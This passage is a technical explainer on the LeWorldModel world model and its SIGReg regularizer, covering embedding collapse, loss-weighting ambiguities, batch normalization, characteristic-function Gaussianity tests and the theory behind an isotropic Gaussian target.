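In the one-number world, the pull toward collapse came through the target. Its strength was 2w(1 − ρ²), or 0.38w for ρ = 0.9. For the less predictable number x₂, with ρ = 0.5, it is 1.5w, and for a leaf that moves at random it is 2w. So the pull is strongest on whatever is hardest to predict, which is what a JEPA's encoder is supposed to leave out. Blocking the gradient through the target stops the collapse, but in this example it also removes the pressure to discard the leaves.

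LeWM keeps the pull and adds a force in the other direction. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (2026), which builds on LeWM, notes that SIGReg includes a factor equal to the batch size. With 128 clips and λ = 0.1, the underlying statistic therefore has a weight of 12.8. At w = 0.1, the pull toward zero in the one-number world is 0.038, while SIGReg pushes outward with a force of about 4. The two balance at w ≈ 0.97, so the embedding ends up slightly narrower than the target Gaussian but nowhere near collapse. (At exactly w = 0 both forces vanish, but a network with random starting weights doesn't begin there.)

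SIGReg keeps every direction of the embedding spread out, so the encoder can't remove an unpredictable detail just by shrinking it. The encoder has to replace that detail with something else, ideally a more predictable fact about the scene.

Other models without a stop-gradient depend on SIGReg just as much. *Sonata* (2026) describes a JEPA for motion sensors worn on the lower back. With λ = 0, the model scored 0.58 at telling people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people, where 0.5 is chance. In another classification test, its F1 score (from 0 to 1) fell to 0.114, below the 0.251 of a model trained by reconstruction.

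A stop-gradient can replace SIGReg in LeWM's setup, at least in a simple environment. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) trained a Two-Room model on the LeWM recipe with a stop-gradient on the target and no regularizer. With no λ to tune, the researchers tuned the encoder's learning rate instead. That fits earlier evidence from BYOL, where a stop-gradient worked only if the predictor kept up with the encoder.

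### What does λ = 0.1 mean?

The paper defines the prediction loss in two ways that differ by a factor of 192. Its first equation sums the squared errors across all 192 embedding coordinates, while its pseudocode averages them. With λ = 0.1, the equation therefore gives SIGReg 192 times less weight relative to prediction than the pseudocode does. The equation would need λ = 19.2 to match the pseudocode's balance.

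With AdamW, this ratio matters more than the overall scale of the loss. The optimizer divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant changes little, but multiplying only one term changes which solution the model reaches.

The pseudocode alone doesn't establish whether the squared errors are averaged or summed over coordinates, because it doesn't run as printed. It passes the difference between the targets and predictions to a function that expects them as two separate inputs. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* lists the original code's prediction loss as a mean squared error, which suggests averaging. The LeJEPA implementation in stable_pretraining, a library LeWM's code also uses, averages too. However, *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which describes a platform for training and comparing world models, prints LeWM's algorithm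 with the squared errors summed over coordinates and averaged only over time. A reader who implemented that version with λ = 0.1 would probably train a different model.

It is also unclear whether the loss includes the batch-size factor, because the paper's formula for the statistic omits it while stable_pretraining multiplies by it. Together, the two ambiguities give four possible losses, all with λ = 0.1.

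An extension of the one-number world shows how much they differ. Suppose all 192 coordinates are equally predictable and shrink together, and let e be the share of their variance that the best predictor can't explain. For embeddings close to collapse, SIGReg without the batch-size factor falls by about 1.62 for each unit of variance the embeddings gain. The prediction loss rises by e if the code averages over coordinates and by 192e if it sums over them. Collapse has the lowest total loss whenever the rise outweighs the fall, and the table gives the value of e above which that happens for a batch of 128.

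| Squared errors | With the batch-size factor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged over coordinates | Never | Above about 16% |
| Summed over coordinates | Above about 11% | Above about 0.08% |

In the one-number world e is 19%, so three of the four versions would collapse. The percentages shouldn't be taken literally, because real embeddings don't start out Gaussian and some coordinates are more predictable than others. Still, a factor of 192 is far beyond the twentyfold range of λ in which LeWM worked well on Push-T. The researchers therefore probably trained the top left version, which averages the errors and includes the batch-size factor.

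In that version, doubling the batch size also doubles SIGReg's weight, so someone who trains with 256 clips would have to halve λ to keep the same balance. The reproduction also found that λ is 0.1 in the paper but 0.09 in the released configuration, which is a trivial discrepancy by comparison.

### Why a projector follows the encoder

The Vision Transformer ends with layer normalization, which conflicts with SIGReg's target. After it, the 192 entries of every vector add up to zero and their squares add up to 192. With only two entries, the possible outputs would be (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no encoder could arrange two points into a Gaussian cloud. With 192 entries, the vectors lie on a sphere of radius √192, about 13.9, and one direction of the space, the one in which all the entries rise together, has no variation at all. (Layer normalization also has a trainable scale and shift for each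 coordinate, but they are the same for every frame, so they only stretch and move the sphere.)

*LeWorldModel* gives this as the reason for the projector, and says that training can't optimize SIGReg effectively without one. An exact match to a Gaussian is indeed impossible, but in 192 dimensions the mismatch is small. The lengths of Gaussian vectors also cluster around 13.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and a random direction barely overlaps with the single missing one. Geometry alone therefore doesn't explain why the projector would be necessary, and the paper reports no run without it. The projector may instead help by making optimization easier.

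The projector replaces layer normalization's constraint with a looser one. It is a small network with a hidden layer of 2,048 units, and it uses batch normalization, which normalizes each unit across frames instead of normalizing within one frame. Batch normalization subtracts the unit's mean over the batch, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a trainable scale and shift. Individual vectors can have any length, so together they can follow a Gaussian distribution.

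During training, batch normalization makes a frame's embedding depend slightly on the other frames in the batch. Afterward, the model uses fixed averages from training, so the dependence disappears. Because these averages are fixed, jepa.cpp can merge the batch normalization into the neighboring weights.

### Does batch normalization itself prevent collapse?

Batch normalization seems like it should prevent collapse. In the one-number world, applying it directly to z = wx, without the trainable scale, gives x or −x for any w other than zero. The loss then stays at 0.19 as w shrinks, so training no longer pushes w toward zero.

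Batch normalization would still allow dimensional collapse, however. If an encoder copies x₁ into both coordinates, batch normalization leaves its output unchanged, since each coordinate already has variance 1. That encoder still has a lower loss than the one that keeps x₁ and x₂. Batch normalization also protects less against complete collapse in LeWM than in the example, because its trainable scale can go to zero, as can the weights of the layer after it. Either would make every embedding the same.

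Researchers had a similar debate about BYOL. Some suspected that its batch normalization, more than its moving average, kept the embeddings apart, because it made the output for each image depend on the others in the batch. BYOL's developers later trained it to nearly the same accuracy with normalization that doesn't mix images, so batch normalization wasn't essential for BYOL. SimSiam is a closer comparison with LeWM. Its projector contained batch normalization, and it still collapsed when Chen and He let gradients flow through both sides, as LeWM does.

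LeWM's ablations leave this question open. They vary the encoder, the predictor's size and the number of embedding coordinates, among other things, but not the normalization in the projector. The best evidence is that the embeddings collapsed when other researchers ran LeWM without SIGReg, including in *LeWAM*. Those runs probably kept the usual projector, in which case batch normalization was present and did not prevent the collapse.

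No one has reported the opposite test, training LeWM with SIGReg but without batch normalization. It would show whether batch normalization helps SIGReg, for example by keeping the hidden units at a reasonable scale early in training. LeWM could need both, even though batch normalization alone is clearly not enough.

### What LeWM takes from LeJEPA, and what it changes

LeWM takes its regularizer directly from LeJEPA and follows it in training without a stop-gradient or a moving average. The two differ mainly in what they predict.

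LeJEPA learns from single pictures. In their minimal implementation, Balestriero and LeCun create several views of each picture by cropping, blurring or flipping it or changing its colors. The prediction loss is the mean squared distance between each view's embedding and the average embedding of all the views. There is no predictor, because all the views should have the same embedding and the average can serve as the prediction.

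That wouldn't work for a world model. If the robot pushes the block to the left, the next embedding should change in a way that depends on the action. A loss that only pulled the embeddings of neighboring frames together would favor an encoder that ignored the movement. LeWM therefore replaces the views with successive frames and adds a predictor that receives the actions.

| | LeJEPA | LeWM |
|---|---|---|
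| What the loss compares | Distorted views of one picture | Successive frames of one clip |
| Source of the prediction | Average embedding of the views | Predictor with past frames and actions |
| Loss | (1 − λ) · L_pred + λ · SIGReg | L_pred + λ · SIGReg |
| Recommended λ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Use of the projector | Training only | Training and planning |

In LeJEPA, people choose what the encoder can ignore when they pick the distortions. Random color changes, for example, train it to treat color as unimportant. LeWM doesn't use distorted views, so whether the encoder keeps a detail depends on how well the model can predict it and on whether it helps spread the embeddings across the space, as SIGReg requires. Some of LeJEPA's distortions would even be harmful in LeWM. Flipping a frame but not its action, for example, would make a push to the left look like a push to the right.

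The two values of λ are hard to compare. LeJEPA's loss also multiplies the prediction term by 1 − λ, so λ = 0.05 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.053, roughly half of LeWM's 0.1. The effective weight also depends on the batch size. Balestriero and LeCun's minimal example uses λ = 0.02 and batches of 256, which gives an effective weight of about 5.2, compared with 12.8 for LeWM. The version in stable_pretraining also defaults to 0.02, but it omits the factor 1 − λ and pools all views into one group before multiplying by the group's size, so with eight views per picture the multiplier is eight times as large.

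How LeJEPA and LeWM use the projector may matter more than the value of λ. After training, LeJEPA discards the projector and uses the vectors that feed into it, so SIGReg shapes the final representation only indirectly. In LeWM, the projector's output is the embedding, so SIGReg acts directly on the space in which the planner measures how far each predicted outcome is from the goal.

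## How does SIGReg measure whether embeddings are Gaussian?

SIGReg takes a group of 128 embeddings and returns one number, which is small if the group looks like a sample from an isotropic Gaussian. Testing this directly in 192 dimensions takes a lot of computation. According to Balestriero and LeCun, the computation needed for existing multivariate tests grows at least as fast as the square of the sample size. SIGReg instead runs many tests that each need little computation, because each one works on a single list of numbers.

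### Projecting onto random directions

At each training step, LeWM draws 1,024 random directions. Each direction is a vector u of length 1, and projecting an embedding z onto it gives a single number, h = u·z. LeJEPA's code makes a direction by filling a vector with standard Gaussian numbers and dividing it by its length, which makes every direction equally likely. For each direction, SIGReg tests 128 numbers, one per embedding.

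If the embeddings follow the isotropic Gaussian N(0, I), their projections onto any direction follow the one-dimensional Gaussian N(0, 1). By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions with the same projections along every direction are identical, so embeddings whose projections all follow N(0, 1) must follow N(0, I).

The theorem requires checking every direction, not just the coordinate axes. The encoder that copies x₁ into both coordinates produces embeddings that are standard Gaussian when projected onto either axis. But along a direction at angle θ, their variance is 1 + sin 2θ, which is 2 on one diagonal and 0 on the other. Projecting onto a random direction reveals this mismatch unless the direction lies along an axis. VICReg needs a separate covariance penalty to detect it.

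### Comparing characteristic functions

SIGReg compares each list of projections with N(0, 1) through its characteristic function,

φ(t) = E[e^{ith}] = E[cos(th)] + i·E[sin(th)]

Here t is a frequency. The function wraps the numbers h around a circle, more tightly for larger t, and φ(t) is their average position. If every h is zero, they all stay at the same point, so φ(t) is 1 at every frequency. For N(0, 1), φ(t) = e^{−t²/2}, which falls toward zero as t grows and the numbers spread around the circle.

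A characteristic function completely determines its distribution, which also explains the Cramér–Wold theorem. The characteristic function of a vector z takes a vector as its argument, which can be written as a length s times a direction u. Its value at su equals the characteristic function of the projection u·z at frequency s. The distributions of the projections in all directions therefore determine the characteristic function of z, and so the distribution of z.

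With a finite batch, SIGReg uses the empirical characteristic function, the average over the N projections in the batch:

φ̂(t) = (1/N) Σ_n e^{ith_n}

The Epps–Pulley statistic measures its distance from the Gaussian one:

T = N ∫ w(t) · |φ̂(t) − e^{−t²/2}|² dt

The weight w(t) = e^{−t²/2} plays down high frequencies, where a small sample is mostly noise. For 128 numbers, φ̂ typically has a size of about 0.09 at high frequencies even when the true value is almost zero. (LeJEPA's text suggests the narrower weight e^{−t²}, but its code uses e^{−t²/2}. The narrower one would cut the penalty for total collapse to about a third.)

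LeJEPA's code approximates the integral with the trapezoidal rule at 17 frequencies from −5 to 5. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models*, which retrained LeWM as a baseline, used 17 frequencies from 0 to 3 and doubled the result, since negative frequencies contribute the same amount as positive ones. Stopping at 3 makes little difference, lowering the value for total collapse by less than 2%. The appendix of *LeWorldModel* gives a range of 0.2 to 4 and doesn't mention doubling. Without doubling, SIGReg would have half the weight the formula implies.

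Finally, SIGReg averages the statistic over the directions:

SIGReg(Z) = (1/M) Σ_m T(Z u_m), with M = 1,024 in LeWM

The statistical theory behind LeJEPA uses the largest of the M values, since one badly non-Gaussian direction is enough to show that the embeddings aren't Gaussian. Balestriero and LeCun chose the average instead because the maximum would send a gradient through only one direction at a time. However, when the loss averages over 1,024 directions, a single bad one barely affects it.

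### What the statistic does to a batch

The formula gives little sense of how SIGReg moves embeddings. One can calculate the integral exactly, however, and without the factor N the result is

(√(2π)/N²) Σ_j Σ_k e^{−(h_j − h_k)²/2} − (2√π/N) Σ_j e^{−h_j²/4} + √(2π/3)

Minimizing the first term pushes the projections apart, and minimizing the second pulls them toward zero. With a large batch, these two effects balance everywhere only if the projections follow N(0, 1).

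Balestriero and LeCun note that the exact integral is the kernel maximum mean discrepancy, a known measure of the distance between distributions, but computing it takes time quadratic in the batch size. A batch of 128 has 8,128 distinct pairs, while the approximation needs 128 × 17 = 2,176 evaluations per direction, a number that grows only linearly with the batch size. The approximation is also easy to split across GPUs, because each GPU averages its own e^{ith} values and only has to exchange those averages with the others.

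### How much does collapse cost?

For Gaussian projections with mean 0 and variance s², ignoring sampling noise, the integral has a simple form:

I(s²) = √(2π) · [1/√(2s² + 1) − 2/√(s² + 2) + 1/√3]

| Variance s² | Integral | Times 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (total collapse) | 0.409 | 52.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.276 | 35.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 0.236 | 30.2 |

A real batch never scores exactly zero, because a finite sample never matches N(0, 1) perfectly. The expected score for 128 numbers drawn from N(0, 1) is √(2π)(1 − 1/√3), or about 1.06. A fully collapsed batch scores about 50 times as much.

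For the encoder that copies x₁ into both coordinates, averaging I(1 + sin 2θ) over all directions gives a score of about 0.099, or 12.7 for a batch of 128. With λ = 0.1, copying adds 1.27 to the loss. It lowers the prediction loss, averaged over the two coordinates, by only 0.28, so copying now raises the total loss.

This margin depends on having only two dimensions. With 192 dimensions, a random direction gives little weight to any one pair of coordinates, so a single duplicated coordinate is much harder to detect. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) found that on finite batches SIGReg can fail to detect even the loss of a quarter of the dimensions.

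### Does the loss include the factor N?

The formula for I(s²) shows why the one-number world collapses if SIGReg omits the factor N. With the factor, λ = 0.1 and a batch of 128, the total loss is

0.19s² + 0.1 · 128 · I(s²)

This total is lowest at s² ≈ 0.94. Without the factor of 128, it falls steadily from 0.19 at s² = 1 to 0.041 at s² = 0.

The appendix of *LeWorldModel* omits the factor, but two other papers give further indirect evidence that LeWM's training included it. LeJEPA has the factor in both its formula and its code. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models*, whose SIGReg also has it, tuned λ for LeWM over values from 0.09 to 0.3, which include LeWM's own setting. If LeWM had trained without the factor, the equivalent λ in that paper's version would have been around 0.0008.

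### Why not test moments?

More familiar tests for a Gaussian compare moments, the averages of h, h², h³ and so on. The Jarque–Bera test, for example, uses the third and fourth moments. Balestriero and LeCun considered an extended version that also checks the mean and variance, but rejected it for two reasons.

First, a finite number of moments doesn't determine a distribution, as their Theorem 3 proves. Suppose h is −√3 or √3 with probability 1/6 each, and 0 with probability 2/3. Its mean is 0, its variance is 1, and its third, fourth and fifth moments are 0, 3 and 0, exactly as for N(0, 1). The extended Jarque–Bera test can't distinguish this distribution from a Gaussian, even though an encoder with such projections has grouped all its inputs into three clumps along that direction.

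The characteristic functions of the three-valued distribution and the Gaussian are close at t = 1 (0.613 and 0.607) but further apart at t = 2 (0.351 and 0.135). On batches of 128, the three-valued distribution has an expected Epps–Pulley score of about 4.6, compared with 1.06 for a true Gaussian.

Adding higher moments makes the test stricter, but the high powers also make the gradients unstable. The derivative of h¹⁰ is 10h⁹, which is 10 at h = 1 and about 2.6 million at h = 4, so one unusual embedding could dominate the update. The gradient also gets noisier. Its variance for the k-th moment scales as k² times the moment of order 2(k − 1). For N(0, 1), that product is 240 at k = 4 and about 3.4 billion at k = 10.

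### Why not sort the values?

Other classical tests, such as Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling, compare cumulative distributions, which give the share of values that fall below each point. These tests can distinguish the three-valued example from a Gaussian. But they require sorting the projections, and Balestriero and LeCun argue that sorting is hard to spread across GPUs and doesn't suit training by gradient descent, since the ranks change in jumps.

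This second argument is weaker because sorting leaves the values intact, so a loss can still send gradients through them while the order stays fixed. Das and Chaudhari, for example, train with a regularizer that sorts the lengths of embeddings and the inner products between their directions. Sorting therefore complicates the engineering more than it prevents training, and the complication matters less for a model such as LeWM, which trains on a single GPU.

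### What do the stability theorems guarantee?

LeJEPA's Theorem 4 shows that the characteristic function avoids the exploding gradients of high moments. A projection h contributes to φ̂ only through e^{ith}, which has size 1 however far out h lies, so the derivative of the integral with respect to any one projection is bounded. With the weight e^{−t²/2}, the bound is 8/N, and the second derivative has a bound of the same kind. The proof omits the factor N that LeJEPA's code includes in the statistic, so the bound for the computed statistic is 8 at any batch size.

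This is useful but doesn't guarantee stable training. The gradient that reaches the network's weights also depends on how much the embedding changes when each weight changes, which the theorem doesn't limit. The theorem also doesn't cover the prediction loss, whose gradient grows with the error.

A bounded gradient can also be too small. In the exact formula, the pull toward zero is proportional to h·e^{−h²/4}. It is strongest at h ≈ 1.4 and billions of times weaker at h = 10, so SIGReg can barely move a distant outlier along that direction. The derivative of a high moment, by contrast, can be too large for such an outlier.

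Theorem 6 concerns the error from using a batch in place of the whole dataset. On average, the integral comes out too large by

(1/N) ∫ w(t) · (1 − |φ(t)|²) dt

where φ is the true characteristic function of the projections. This bias shrinks as 1/N, as does its effect on the gradient. (With the factor N, the bias itself stays fixed, at 1.06 for a true Gaussian, while the rest of the statistic grows with the batch. Its relative effect is the same.)

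The bias is zero for collapsed embeddings and grows as embeddings spread out, so it favors slightly narrow ones. This happens because the double sum in the exact formula also pairs each projection with itself, and such a pair exerts no repulsion. For Gaussian embeddings, SIGReg alone is therefore lowest on average at a variance of 0.984 with batches of 128, and at 0.88 with batches of 16. Balestriero and LeCun report that the bias was no concern even with batches of 16. In the one-number world at LeWM's settings, it lowers the best variance only from 0.94 to 0.93.

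### Are 1,024 directions enough?

The Cramér–Wold theorem requires all directions, but SIGReg uses 1,024, which is very few in a space of 192 dimensions. LeJEPA gives two arguments for why they suffice.

One result is a bound for a fixed set of M directions. If the embeddings pass the test perfectly along all of them, the average mismatch over all other directions is at most a constant times M^{−2α/(K−1)}, where K is the number of dimensions and α measures how smooth the distribution of the embeddings is. For K = 192, doubling the number of directions lowers the bound by only 0.7% if α = 1, but halves it if α is about 96. Balestriero and LeCun say that the argument needs a large α. They expect the distribution to become smooth as it approaches a Gaussian, which is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

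The other, more convincing argument is that SIGReg draws new directions at every step, so an encoder can't settle into an arrangement that looks Gaussian only along a fixed set. After 1,000 steps, LeWM has tested more than a million directions. In Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, as few as 16 directions redrawn at each step did better than thousands of fixed ones.

In a deliberately hard test, they also drew 100 points from a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions and rearranged two of the coordinates so that the points formed an X when those coordinates were plotted against each other. They then moved the points by gradient descent on SIGReg, using 10 new random directions at each step. The X spread out into a Gaussian cloud, even though a random direction lies almost entirely outside the plane of those two coordinates. The experiment had no network or prediction loss, so it shows only that SIGReg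 can detect such a defect when nothing counteracts it.

### VICReg as a weaker version of the same test

The projection scheme works with any one-dimensional test. Balestriero and LeCun show what happens if the Epps–Pulley statistic gives way to one that checks only the mean and the standard deviation:

T = mean(h)² + (std(h) − 1)²

The variance along a direction u is uᵀCu, where C is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. If this equals 1 along each axis, every diagonal entry of C is 1. Along the direction halfway between axes i and j, the variance is (C_ii + C_jj)/2 + C_ij, so it can equal 1 only if C_ij = 0. With enough directions, the test therefore requires C = I, in addition to mean 0. These are essentially VICReg's constraints, which keep the coordinates spread out and uncorrelated.

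The match isn't exact, because VICReg penalizes a standard deviation only when it is too small and doesn't constrain the mean. Embeddings with a standard deviation of 3 would satisfy VICReg but not this test. Balestriero and LeCun say that LeJEPA with this test recovers VICReg, which is fair as a description of what both losses rule out.

An X-shaped distribution can pass a test of means and standard deviations without being Gaussian. Let x₁ be standard Gaussian and let x₂ equal x₁ or −x₁, each with probability one half. Both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so neither VICReg nor the mean-and-deviation test detects a problem. But half of all projections onto the diagonal are exactly zero, so the projected distribution is not Gaussian. The Epps–Pulley integral along that direction is about 0.052, or 6.6 for a batch of 128.

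### Can SIGReg replace the older safeguards?

Unlike BYOL and SimSiam, LeJEPA did not collapse when Balestriero and LeCun trained it without a predictor, a stop-gradient or a slowly moving teacher network. Vision Transformers did improve slightly when an averaged copy of the encoder produced the targets.

The result held across about 50 architectures from eight families. They trained these on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, tuning the learning rate and weight decay, and linear classifiers on the frozen embeddings reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy. On the full ImageNet, their highest reported accuracy was 79%, with a ViT-H/14.

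LeJEPA's training loss also tracked the quality of the embeddings better than V-JEPA's, which was only weakly related to it. Across runs with different settings, the rank correlation between LeJEPA's training loss and classification accuracy was about 85%. Dividing the loss by λ^0.4, to make runs with different λ comparable, raised the correlation to nearly 99%. Researchers can therefore use the loss to choose between models without labels, at least for image classification.

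Balestriero and LeCun then varied SIGReg's settings while training a ViT-Large on ImageNet for 100 epochs. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings.

| What they varied | Values | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Integration points (range −5 to 5, 512 directions) | 5 / 17 / 41 | 73.71 / 74.21 / 74.15 |
| Integration range (17 points, 512 directions) | ±1 / ±3 / ±5 | 72.13 / 74.16 / 74.21 |
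| Directions (17 points, range −5 to 5) | 512 / 2,048 | 74.21 / 74.80 |
| Batch size | 128 / 256 / 512 / 1,024 | 72.20 / 74.15 / 74.72 / 74.07 |
| Projector output dimensions (1,024 directions) | 64 / 256 / 1,024 | 75.29 / 74.56 / 73.65 |

None of these runs collapsed. The number of integration points had a negligible effect, but restricting the range to ±1 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, so Balestriero and LeCun's conclusion that both effects are negligible is too strong for the range. Within ±1, the test is sensitive to little besides the mean and variance, and would barely detect the three-valued distribution. Testing the finer shape of the distribution may therefore add roughly two percentage points on ImageNet, though the narrower range also weakens SIGReg overall.

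Das and Chaudhari interpret the same results less favorably, noting that accuracy varies by up to 3.8 points depending on the number of views, the number of directions and the integration settings. (Their figure must leave out the runs with only one global view, a large crop that serves as a target, where accuracy fell as low as 53.06%.) A few points matter little compared with collapse, but they can exceed the difference between two competing methods.

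The batch-size results are harder to interpret because SIGReg is multiplied by the batch size, N. If λ stayed the same, going from 128 to 1,024 images also made SIGReg eight times as strong relative to the prediction loss, so the 2.5-point spread reflects both changes. The batch size LeWM uses, 128, performed worst.

SIGReg acts on the projector's output. As that output grew from 64 to 1,024 dimensions, accuracy fell by 1.64 points with 1,024 directions but by only 0.79 points with 4,096, which fits the doubts about using too few directions. LeWM's output has 192 dimensions, toward the easier end of that range.

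## Why aim for a Gaussian, and what has been proved?

SIGReg's projection scheme could also test for other distributions. Balestriero and LeCun chose the isotropic Gaussian because nobody knows during training what the embeddings will be used for. Someone may later fit a probe to predict some quantity from the frozen embeddings, so the embeddings should have a distribution that keeps the probe's error low whatever that quantity is.

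### Linear probes favor equal spread

Linear probes are usually trained with a penalty of strength κ on the squared size of their weights. In a direction where the embeddings have variance v, the penalty shrinks the correct weight by a fraction κ/(v + κ).

If two directions each have variance 1 and κ = 0.1, the probe's weight is 9% too small whichever direction the target depends on. If the variances are instead 1.8 and 0.2, which keeps the total at 2, the weight is 5% too small along the wide direction and 33% too small along the narrow one. LeJEPA's first lemma generalizes this by proving that for any unequal spread, there is a task on which the probe has more bias than it would with equal spread.

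The second lemma drops the penalty and concerns the variance of the fitted weights, or how much they change from one training sample to another. This variance is proportional to the sum of 1/v over the directions. The sum is 2 when v is 1 in both directions and 5.6 when v is 1.8 in one and 0.2 in the other.

Without a penalty, unequal spread in the embeddings makes the least-squares weights less certain but doesn't make predictions on similar data any worse. The weight along a direction with little spread is uncertain, but it multiplies small numbers, so the two effects cancel. Least squares without a penalty makes the same predictions after any invertible rescaling of the embeddings.

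Both lemmas depend only on the covariance matrix, so they hold equally well for the X-shaped distribution that VICReg can't distinguish from a Gaussian.

### Where the Gaussian comes in

The case for a Gaussian shape rests on nonlinear probes. A nearest-neighbor probe averages the labels of all training embeddings within a radius r. If the embeddings are denser on the right, more of the neighbors lie on the right, and if the label also increases to the right, the average comes out too high. For small r, the bias at a point z is approximately

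r²/(K + 2) · [∇η(z)·∇log p(z) + ½Δη(z)]

where K is the number of dimensions, η the label, p the density of the embeddings, and Δη the label's curvature. Balestriero and LeCun square this and average it over the embeddings and over tasks whose labels have no preferred direction of change. The part that depends on p is proportional to the Fisher information,

J(p) = E‖∇log p(z)‖²

which measures how steeply the density changes. For a given covariance matrix C, J is at least the trace of C⁻¹, and only a Gaussian reaches that value. With a fixed total variance, the trace is lowest when all directions have the same variance. Together, these steps make the isotropic Gaussian the unique minimizer.

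In the two-direction example, J is 2 for a Gaussian with equal variances and 5.6 for one with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The distribution's exact shape can matter much less. A logistic distribution, which resembles a Gaussian with slightly heavier tails, has J = 1.10 at variance 1, compared with 1 for the Gaussian.

The theorem also covers kernel probes, which average all labels but give nearby embeddings more weight. For these probes, the proof does not fully establish the theorem. It derives an upper bound on the squared bias, for labels with limited slope and curvature, and shows that the isotropic Gaussian minimizes that bound. Another distribution could have a higher bound but a lower bias. The nearest-neighbor proof also has a gap when the label's slope and curvature are correlated, because another term of the same order can then depend on p.

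The formulas also assume small neighborhoods, which is a bigger problem for LeWM. Two random draws from N(0, I) in 192 dimensions are typically about 19.6 apart, while the density changes substantially over a distance of about 1. A neighborhood small enough for the formulas to hold would therefore almost always be empty. The theorem is a reasonable motivation for the Gaussian target, but it doesn't prove that the target is optimal for LeWM's 192-dimensional embeddings.

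### Is the worst case the right case?

Balestriero and LeCun describe their result as minimizing the worst-case risk over downstream tasks. Das and Chaudhari reply that natural tasks have structure and can benefit from unequal spread. In the linear probe example, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, a target that depends on the wide direction loses only 5% of its weight, compared with 9% under equal spread. Choosing an unequal spread means guessing which directions will matter, and someone who knows something about the tasks can guess well.

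LeWM's users know quite a lot about the task. The planner uses squared distance to a goal, so directions with more variance count for more. On Push-T, giving the block's position more variance than an irrelevant detail could be useful, but SIGReg pushes every direction towards the same variance.

Das and Chaudhari also argue that LeJEPA's two losses conflict. In an isotropic Gaussian, an embedding's length is independent of its direction. The prediction loss favors a dependence. If all views of picture i have length ρ_i, that loss is proportional to

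Σ ρ_i² D_i

where D_i measures how much the views disagree in direction. Suppose a clear picture has D = 0.1, an ambiguous one has D = 0.4, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. Giving the ambiguous picture the longer embedding yields 0.1 + 1.6 = 1.7, and giving it the shorter one yields 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The overall distribution of lengths is the same either way, so the prediction loss favors short embeddings for ambiguous pictures.

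They tested this on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, by replacing SIGReg with separate penalties on lengths and directions. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy was 81.00% with these two penalties, 79.98% with a third that made lengths and directions independent, and 78.92% with SIGReg. This suggests that full independence lowers image classification accuracy by about one percentage point, though an extra penalty can also hurt simply by making optimization harder.

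### When do embeddings match the world's variables?

Embeddings can be Gaussian and still scramble the variables that generated the images. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) asked when training must recover those variables.

The analysis describes the world by N hidden variables z, such as the angles of a robot's joints. An unknown function turns z into an image, and the encoder turns the image into an embedding, h(z). Ideally, h(z) is a linear function of z, because a linear probe could then recover the variables exactly.

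The theory assumes that the variables are independent of one another and evolve separately, that their distribution stays the same over time, and that each variable's next value is a function of its current value, plus independent noise. The main theorem also assumes that the variables are Gaussian and that each one changes like the state of the one-number world (ρ times its current value, plus noise that keeps the variance at 1), with the same ρ for all of them.

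There are no actions and no predictor. The loss is LeJEPA's, the squared distance between h(z) and h(z′), with the embeddings constrained to follow N(0, I). Each coordinate therefore has variance 1 and contributes 2(1 − c) to the loss, where c is the correlation between its present and next values. Minimizing the loss selects the coordinates with the highest correlation over time.

The proof breaks each coordinate into Hermite polynomials, the first three of which are x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. They are uncorrelated with each other when x is standard Gaussian, and together they can represent any function of x with finite variance. (With several variables, products such as x₁x₂ also appear, and count as degree 2.)

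Consider the second polynomial. The expected value of x′² is ρ²x² + (1 − ρ²), so the expected value of x′² − 1 is ρ²(x² − 1). One step multiplies x by ρ on average, but it multiplies x² − 1 by ρ², and a polynomial of degree d by ρ^d. If a coordinate has a share w_d of its variance at degree d, its correlation over time is

c = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to 1 and ρ is below 1, so c can't exceed ρ, and equals ρ only if the coordinate is entirely linear. With ρ = 0.9, a coordinate that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.882 and a loss of 0.236, compared with a loss of 0.2 for an entirely linear one. Training removes nonlinear distortion because it makes a coordinate less predictable.

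Once every coordinate is linear, h(z) must equal Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, because the coordinates must be uncorrelated with variance 1. Klindt and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, taking standard results such as the Hermite formulas as axioms.

### Whitening is enough, but the world must be Gaussian

That argument requires the embeddings only to be whitened, meaning that their covariance matrix is the identity, and not to be Gaussian. VICReg's penalties also aim for whitening, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer SIGReg to VICReg. In synthetic experiments with a Gaussian world, both methods recovered up to 2,048 variables with an R² above 0.999.

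The converse theorem shows that if every optimal encoder under whitening is linear, the world's hidden variables must be Gaussian. The proof treats each variable as a continuous random process and finds the function of it that changes most slowly. That function is always increasing or always decreasing, but it is a straight line only if the variable is Gaussian. For other distributions, the encoder stretches some parts of the variable's scale and compresses others.

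The converse follows almost immediately when the embeddings are constrained to be exactly Gaussian. If Qz is Gaussian, then z must be too, because z is a rotation of Qz.

Gaussian variables alone don't guarantee recovery, though. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a world that flips the sign of every value between −1 and 1 before applying the usual transition. The distribution stays Gaussian, but the Hermite argument no longer applies.

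They also varied the shape of the hidden distribution from heavy-tailed to nearly uniform. Recovery was best for the Gaussian with both SIGReg and VICReg, but SIGReg worked better than VICReg with heavy tails. This is better evidence for SIGReg than the main theorem is.

### Variables that change at different speeds

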